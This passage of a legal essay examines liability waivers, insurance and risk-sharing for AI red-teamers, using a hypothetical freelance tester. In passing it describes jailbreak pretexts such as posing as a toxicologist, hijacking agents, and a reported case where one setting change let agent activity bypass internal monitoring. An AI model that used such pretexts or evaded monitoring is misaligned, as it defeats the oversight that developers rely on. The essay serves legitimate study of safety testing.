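Some definitions handle authorised testing better than others. Michigan's bill refers to any cyberattack that a model conducts or assists, and makes no exception for one the target agreed to. Connecticut's law defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation, or beyond it, that impairs data or a system, so an authorised test falls outside the category of risk that developers there must plan for. But the law doesn't require a developer to help Ruth with that test or keep her account open.

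Some European countries protect security researchers by law. Since 2023, Belgium has allowed people to look for vulnerabilities without the owner's consent, provided they intend no harm, do only what is necessary and report promptly to the organisation and the national cybersecurity centre. Portugal adopted a similar defence in 2025, but it excludes researchers who seek financial gain beyond their normal professional pay, so a bounty hunter would need to know whether a prize counts as normal pay.

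In one respect, these laws are more useful to Ruth than a company's safe harbour, because the state grants the protection. But they were written for ordinary computer vulnerabilities, and it is unclear whether they cover a prompt that makes a chatbot give dangerous medical advice.

### Regulators, and relief for companies that report

A regulator can investigate a leak even if nobody sues. Under the EU's data protection law, it could also investigate Ruth if she keeps copies of the travellers' records and decides how to use them. She would be much safer if she reported the leak immediately and agreed with the agency how to delete her copies.

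In November 2026 the White House's AI task force suggested that regulators should be more lenient. It is not entirely clear towards whom, but two accounts describe relief for victims of cyberattacks. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* cites a spokesperson's statement that members met on 12 November and discussed how operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy firms, could disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* reports that the task force encouraged agencies not to penalise companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed.

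Bloomberg, relying on an anonymous official, also reported that officials had urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, and possibly longer, so that AI companies would report serious ones, according to *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* in the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News. A month earlier, the same task force had warned developers that they must report and fix incidents or face unspecified consequences.

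On any of these accounts, the proposal offers individual testers nothing, because it concerns how government agencies treat companies. It is also only a recommendation, and according to IBTimes UK, the task force did not say whether new rules would follow. If the travel agency reported the leak, a regulator might not fine it, but the 400 travellers could still sue both the agency and Ruth. A red-teaming firm that reported its own failed sandbox might ask for the same leniency as an AI company, although the accounts include no promise of it.

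An older law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, offers firmer protection but may soon lapse. It shields companies from some lawsuits when they monitor their networks or share information about digital threats. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that a stopgap measure keeps these protections in place only until 11 December 2026, and that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend them through 2035. Even if Congress extends them, the Act would help Ruth only when she passes on a warning about a threat, and would not cover the damage she did while finding it.

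## Do the usual exceptions suit AI safety testing?

Ruth and an organiser can't sign away a stranger's rights, but they can divide the remaining risk between themselves. A cautious lawyer would probably divide it using the traditional exceptions, which courts developed in disputes over summer camps, burglar alarms and tomato seed. Those disputes didn't involve anyone whose job was to make something go wrong, as a safety tester's is.

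Suppose Ruth and the organiser release each other from all claims connected with her testing, except claims arising from fraud, gross negligence or intentional misconduct. Because the waiver is mutual, either side can still be sued under each exception.

### Intentional misconduct: what did the tester intend?

Ruth deliberately writes prompts that the usage policy forbids, hoping to get output that it also forbids. If "misconduct" meant breaking any rule on purpose, the waiver would stop protecting her as soon as she did her job. A court would probably reject that reading because it would make the organiser's promise worthless, but Ruth might have to pay a lawyer to get that ruling.

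Safety testers attack systems on purpose, just as boxers hit each other on purpose. Either commits misconduct only by breaking the rules, as a boxer does by hitting after the bell or hiding a weight in a glove. In March 2026 a researcher from METR spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, METR found that changing a single software setting relabelled an agent's activity, so that it bypassed the monitoring entirely. An employee who secretly did this would seem to have committed serious misconduct, but Anthropic had invited METR to look for this kind of weakness.

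The exception should therefore apply if the tester had a wrongful purpose or knowingly went beyond what the organiser allowed. A tester can follow every rule and still mean harm, for example by extracting instructions for a toxin through an approved test and planning to sell them. Good intentions also don't entitle a tester to probe a hospital's server that she knows is off limits. But the exception shouldn't apply if a well-meaning tester attacks an address on the organiser's list without realising that the organiser has sold it.

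A contract could include this definition: "Intentional misconduct means harming someone on purpose, or knowingly using a system or method that these terms forbid. Making a model produce prohibited output is not misconduct in itself."

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* acknowledges that the hard part is defining precisely what work is permitted. Activity logs help because they can show when a tester strays outside the agreed systems or misuses access the organiser granted.

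### Gross negligence: an extreme departure from what?

A court must know what ordinary care is to decide whether Ruth departed drastically from it. Most jurors have some idea of how to watch a child in a swimming pool, but far fewer know how a careful tester isolates an AI agent or where she should store a transcript about pathogens.

Published standards could help, but most deal with other kinds of testing. NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices for AI evaluation in early 2026 as "only beginning to emerge". The guide is voluntary and covers only automated benchmarks, in which software gives a model a set of tasks and marks the answers. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union, published advice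 for outside evaluators. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* expressly excludes red-teaming and tests of agents, and refers readers to other documents, including an example protocol from METR, for help with configuring a sandbox.

A planned international specification would fit the work much better. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* is meant to cover how to plan, carry out and report red-teaming of any AI system. ISO and IEC registered the project in April 2025. Neither their listing nor the one in *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards institute DIN, shows a finished document that a court could apply to Ruth.

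The closest thing to a working standard comes from CREST, a non-profit that accredits cybersecurity firms. *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* (Tarre, 2026) reported in August that CREST had set requirements for firms that test products built on generative AI. Buyers previously had no independent way to check whether a testing firm understood the technology, according to Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers*. If an accredited firm caused an accident, the claimant's lawyer could compare its conduct with CREST's requirements. The requirements would be less useful against Ruth, because CREST wrote them for companies and a freelancer isn't careless just because she lacks a new accreditation.

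AI companies also offer advice on testing. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) is meant to inform what it calls "emerging standards", but it covers how to measure a model's abilities and safeguards accurately, not how to prevent accidents. It would also be odd to let a company's preferences define ordinary care for everyone who tests its products.

Researchers haven't agreed on a definition of red-teaming. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that automated methods have made red-teaming harder to distinguish from benchmarking. A witness who called a precaution "normal in red-teaming" might be describing only one branch of the field.

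A court would probably borrow standards from conventional security testing, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends that AI testers do the same. Security firms normally agree on written rules of engagement before they attack a system, so a tester who attacked a company's live agent without a written scope would look careless. Conventional security offers less guidance on how to handle a model's description of a pathogen.

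*Operational Agency* (2026) argues that if the industry regards red-teaming as best practice, a developer's failure to do it can be evidence of inadequate care. The same reasoning could apply to a tester who ignores an accepted precaution. But that would show only ordinary negligence, which the waiver covers, so the organiser would still have to prove an extreme departure from accepted care.

If Ruth gives an agent real passwords and an internet connection and then goes to bed, a jury won't need a technical standard to find her reckless. Cases are harder when competent people disagree about what precautions to take. One firm might try to reach the internet from inside its sandbox before every test, while another trusts the supplier's settings. Without a settled practice, two experts could honestly give a jury opposite answers about whether the second firm was reckless.

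New York's test, reckless indifference, may suit such a young field better than California's because it depends more on what the tester knew than on what other testers usually do. Testing firms have had a public warning to check their sandboxes since August 2026, when OpenAI disclosed the incidents at its outside testing partners.

### Fraud: lying to a model and lying to a person

Ruth tests chatbots by lying to them, telling one that she is a toxicologist and another that its developer has approved her request. The organiser knows that testers do this and has asked her to do it, so she isn't defrauding the organiser.

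Someone who lies to a model can still cheat a company. Suppose Ruth persuades an airline's AI agent to refund $600 for a flight she never booked. She has done what the bounty asked if she reports the flaw and returns the money. But if she keeps the money, it shouldn't matter much that she lied to software instead of a clerk.

The exception fits best when a tester deceives the organiser directly. Ruth might edit a transcript, or report that an attack worked six times in ten when it worked once. The standard report form that Longpre and Appel propose would make such deception harder, because testers would use it to give the steps needed to reproduce a flaw and, if the flaw is in a model's output, figures on how often it appears.

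An organiser that can't reproduce a result shouldn't assume Ruth invented it. A prompt that works one time in five has about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of failing five times in a row. To prove fraud, the organiser needs evidence that she knew her report was false, such as a log she altered before submitting it.

### Five cases

The table applies the three exceptions to five situations. The answers assume a sensible reading of each term, and a court could disagree.

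| What happens | Intentional misconduct? | Gross negligence? | Fraud? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's transcripts of hazardous biology answers leak from an online folder | No; she meant to obtain the answers, not to publish them | Unlikely for one wrong setting; likely if she ignored a warning | Only if she had falsely told the organiser that she had deleted them |
| Ruth hijacks an agent and it emails 3,000 real customers | Only if she knew the customers were real | Possibly by the organiser, if it called the customers fictional without checking | No; neither side meant to deceive anyone |
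| Ruth opens four accounts to get round a daily limit | Yes, if the terms forbid it and she knew | No; she acted deliberately and created little danger | Only if she used them to claim money or benefits meant for four people |
| The organiser supplies a different model from the one it promised | Yes, if it did so to harm or mislead her | Possibly, if it ignored complaints | Yes, if it knew and wanted her to rely on the promise |
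| The organiser doesn't warn Ruth about disturbing content | Rarely; few organisers want testers to suffer | Possibly, if it took no precautions at all | Yes, if it knowingly described the work as mild |

In the first case, Ruth has obtained the answers for a bounty like Anthropic's. Suppose she saves them in a folder that anyone with the link can open, and a stranger copies them. The mutual waiver would probably block a negligence claim by the organiser, but the organiser might still sue her for breaching her confidentiality agreement unless the waiver also covered breaches of contract. The two documents therefore need to be consistent.

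This outcome is uncomfortable because a small slip could help someone build a weapon. A lawsuit against Ruth would do little about that. The organiser could prevent the leak by letting testers read hazardous answers only on its own system, where they can't copy them.

In the second case, the organiser tells Ruth that the agent's address book is fictional, but an engineer has connected the real one. The agent tells 3,000 customers that their accounts are about to close, and the organiser spends $25,000 dealing with the confusion. Ruth did what the organiser asked, so the waiver should protect her.

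Now suppose that replies from worried customers appear on her screen after the first 50 emails. She now knows that the agent is reaching real people, but she lets it continue because she wants an impressive demonstration. The exception should make her responsible for the other 2,950 emails but not for the first 50.

In the third case, the organiser allows each tester 200 prompts a day, and Ruth uses four accounts to finish sooner, which costs the organiser $900 in extra computing. She meant no harm, but she knew she was breaking the rules. It seems fair that she should owe the $900. It would be much less fair if she also lost her protection for an unrelated accident that same week, so the exception should cover only losses that the misconduct caused.

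Another programme might reward similar conduct, as OpenAI's safety bounty does. HackerOne advises researchers to ask before engaging in borderline conduct, which is good advice here because one email could settle the question.

The organiser is at fault in the fourth case. Anthropic promises its bounty testers access to a version that reflects the model and safeguards in public use. Suppose a different company makes the same promise but connects Ruth to a version with stronger safeguards, and she wastes six weeks on it. If a technician forgot to update the connection, the waiver prevents her from recovering anything. If managers chose the stronger version so that they could advertise that nobody had broken their model, she has a good claim for fraud.

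Ruth might never find out which it was, because she couldn't easily compare notes with other testers under confidentiality terms like Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists the system tested and its access to tools among the details that assessments increasingly need to disclose. If the organiser gave every tester a dated record of the version they attacked, Ruth could at least prove she had received the wrong version.

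In the fifth case, a recruiter who forgets to send the warning has probably committed only ordinary negligence. The length of Ruth's illness affects how much she could claim, but not how negligent the recruiter was.

### Are the exceptions worth keeping?

Courts have applied these exceptions to many industries, so a lawyer can give Ruth at least a rough idea of what they mean. A clause written for AI testing might be easier for testers to understand, but no judge would have interpreted it yet. The usual exceptions have less of an advantage here than it seems, because no known ruling addresses how they apply to red-teaming either.

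Many courts would impose the exceptions anyway, but an organiser can do more than the law requires and accept responsibility for its ordinary negligence too.

The exceptions are useful against people who use research as a cover. Someone who threatens to publish customers' records unless the company pays shouldn't be able to rely on a waiver.

The exceptions can also hurt honest testers like Ruth. A company that resents an embarrassing report could accuse her of gross negligence, and the facts may be complicated enough to need a trial. If her defence costs $40,000 and the bounty paid $3,000, she is $37,000 worse off even if the jury agrees with her. A judge may dismiss a weak accusation early. A waiver with these exceptions still protects her more than no waiver, since without one the company could also sue her for ordinary negligence, but it protects her less than rules that someone could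 check against a log.

Careful testers may be the most easily deterred, since they are more likely to read the terms. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that legal risk also gives evaluators a reason to narrow their tests. Longpre and Appel believe many researchers don't report flaws at all, partly because they lack legal protection. Neither work separates the effect of these exceptions from that of legal risk in general, so it is hard to know how many testers a gross negligence exception deters.

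A more basic objection is that the exceptions depend on how badly someone behaved, not how much damage they did. Ruth can sue an engineer who deletes a single afternoon's work out of spite, but she recovers nothing if the engineer mistypes a network address and destroys a year of it. A defender of the exceptions could reply that Ruth agreed to accept the risk of honest mistakes, and that outsiders, who may suffer the worst accidents, have waived nothing. But the right to sue does outsiders little good if the person responsible has no money.

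### When the tester cannot pay

Suppose Ruth has $20,000 and wants to test an AI agent at home. The agent has a 1% chance of escaping and doing $1 million of damage to other people's systems. An isolated network would cost her $5,000 and remove the risk.

The network costs $5,000 and the expected harm is $10,000 (1% of $1 million), so the network is worth buying. But Ruth has only $20,000 to pay damages with, so her expected liability is $200 (1% of $20,000). If money is her only concern, she won't buy the network.

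Economists call someone in this position judgment-proof. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) showed that people treat a liability larger than their assets as if it were equal to their assets. Their expected cost is therefore the probability of an accident multiplied by the smaller of the harm and their assets.

| Tester's assets | Expected liability without the network | Is the $5,000 network worth buying for the tester? |
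|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $200 | No |
| $100,000 | $1,000 | No |
| $500,000 | $5,000 | Just breaks even |
| $1 million or more | $10,000 | Yes |

The problem is milder under a negligence rule than under strict liability, where people pay for any harm they cause, however careful they were. Suppose a cheaper network costs $2,000 and halves the risk to 0.5%, and that a court would regard buying it as reasonable care. Under strict liability, a tester with $300,000 who bought the network would cut her expected payments from $3,000 to $1,500, saving less than the network costs. Under a negligence rule, buying it would free her from liability and save her the full $3,000, so she would buy it. Ruth would save only $200, so she still wouldn't.

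An exception for gross negligence doesn't solve this problem. Ruth can lose at most $20,000, whether a court calls her mistake ordinary or gross. An uncapped indemnity can't make her more careful once it exceeds what she owns, but it can make her bankruptcy more likely. The gross negligence exception gives a rich organiser a much stronger reason to be careful, because the organiser could have to pay the $1 million.

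Low expected liability also encourages people to run tests that aren't worth the risk. If Ruth ignores the value of her time, she will go ahead without the network for any expected reward above $200, even if nobody would gain $10,000 from what she finds.

These figures assume that she cares only about money, but real testers also worry about their reputation, prison and hurting people. The model also leaves out the many people who benefit from a useful safety report without paying for it. Driving away testers could therefore do more harm than driving away people whose risky hobby benefits only themselves.

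### Three other ways to handle the risk

An organiser could replace some of the vague exceptions with a list of forbidden acts, require testers to buy insurance, or itself bear the risk of authorised testing. The table applies each idea to Ruth's $5,000 network, assuming that insurance covers the full $1 million at a price equal to the average cost of claims, although a real policy would cost more.

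| Arrangement | Cost of going without the network | Cost of using it | Likely result | Money for victims if an accident still happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual exceptions only | $200 to Ruth | $5,000 to Ruth | No network | Up to $20,000 from Ruth |
| List of forbidden acts, with a check before testing | Ruth can't take part | $5,000 to Ruth | She buys it or stays out | Up to $20,000 from Ruth |
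| Compulsory insurance, and the insurer can check her network | $10,000 to Ruth | $5,000 to Ruth | She buys it | Up to $1 million from the insurer |
| Compulsory insurance, and the insurer can't check | $10,000 to Ruth | $15,000 to Ruth | No network | Up to $1 million from the insurer |
| Organiser bears the risk | $10,000 to the organiser | $5,000 to the organiser | The organiser provides it | Up to $1 million, if the organiser has it |

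A list for Ruth's test might forbid her to:

- attack any system that the scope doesn't name;
- connect an agent to the internet or leave it running unattended;
- use real people's accounts or data;
- copy hazardous output from the organiser's system;
- continue after noticing that a test has reached an outsider;
- edit the logs that she submits.

Ruth could understand this list without a lawyer, and the organiser could check most of it without needing a jury to decide what "gross" means. The list could serve as the rules of engagement that Longpre and Appel favour. The EU code's conditions for evaluators are another partial model.

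A list of rules depends on its writer foreseeing the dangers, so a new kind of attack might do great harm without breaking any rule. Shavell makes the same point about safety regulation, which is only as good as the regulator's ability to devise the rules. Rules that are too strict could also make the testing pointless, since it is hard to test a web-browsing agent realistically without web access. The contract would still need an exception for deliberate harm.

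The organiser should check the most important precautions before Ruth starts, because a clear rule doesn't increase the damages she can afford to pay if she breaks it. For instance, the organiser could ask her to run a small program that tries to reach the internet from inside her sandbox.

Compulsory insurance would provide money for victims and might also make testers more careful. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, considers someone with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Cutting that chance to 0.9% would reduce their expected liability by only $100. If they had to carry $500,000 of insurance, the same improvement could lower their premium by $500.

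This works only if the insurer can see the improvement. Otherwise the policy can make matters worse, because Ruth would pay the same $10,000 whether or not she isolated the agent, and she would no longer risk her own savings. An insurer could probably verify her network setup, but it would have much more trouble telling whether she was watching the agent at two in the morning.

The premium would also take half of Ruth's savings before she had earned anything. Shavell warns that insurance requirements can exclude people whose participation would do more good than harm, including people who are paid only after the activity. Bounty hunters fit that description closely. Requiring less cover would exclude fewer of them but leave less money for victims. Requiring testers to own a large sum would be even harder on freelancers like Ruth, who couldn't meet that requirement by buying a policy.

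If the organiser bears the risk, it has a reason to spend $5,000 to avoid $10,000 of expected harm. Shavell explains that extending liability to a related party reduces risk when that party has assets and can control the other person's actions. An employer's responsibility for its staff is the usual example.

AI organisers often have a good deal of control over testing, because they can provide the test environment, record every prompt and switch off an agent that misbehaves. A shared environment may also be cheaper. One that cost $50,000 and served 100 testers would cost $500 per tester, a tenth of what Ruth would pay for her own network. An insurer could inspect that one environment instead of 100 homes.

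Ruth might take less care if she knew that the organiser would pay. That concern is reasonable for a testing firm with millions in the bank, whose contract should probably keep the exception for gross negligence. It matters much less for Ruth, because the threat of liability was worth only $200 to her. The organiser could still withhold her reward if she broke the rules.

The promise must cover claims by outsiders, or the owners of the damaged systems could still take Ruth's savings. If the organiser accepts the risk in writing and can pay, it also avoids the problem Brundage and colleagues warn against, in which nobody is held responsible for the harm.

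Some organisers can't cover a large loss. A university laboratory may not have $1 million to spare, and would need its own insurance or a sponsor willing to share the risk. Larger companies might limit their liability by admitting fewer testers. After an expensive accident, they would also have a reason to argue that the tester had gone outside the programme's scope. Researchers who test a product without joining any programme would have no organiser to protect them.

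For individual testers, a contract could combine the list with a promise from the organiser: "The organiser will cover losses and outside claims that result from testing within scope. The tester remains responsible for losses she causes on purpose, by knowingly breaking a listed rule, or by submitting results she knows are false."

Under that wording, Ruth would pay for the 2,950 emails she allowed the agent to send, but not for the first 50. She would owe $900 for the extra accounts if the list prohibited them. She would be responsible for the leaked biology answers if she copied them despite knowing the rule, but the organiser would bear the loss if its own storage failed. The organiser should also pay for her wasted time if a clerical error gave her the wrong model, and for her treatment if a recruiter forgot to give her the warning. The contract should therefore state that "losses" include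 the tester's own and that the promise applies even when the organiser was only ordinarily negligent.
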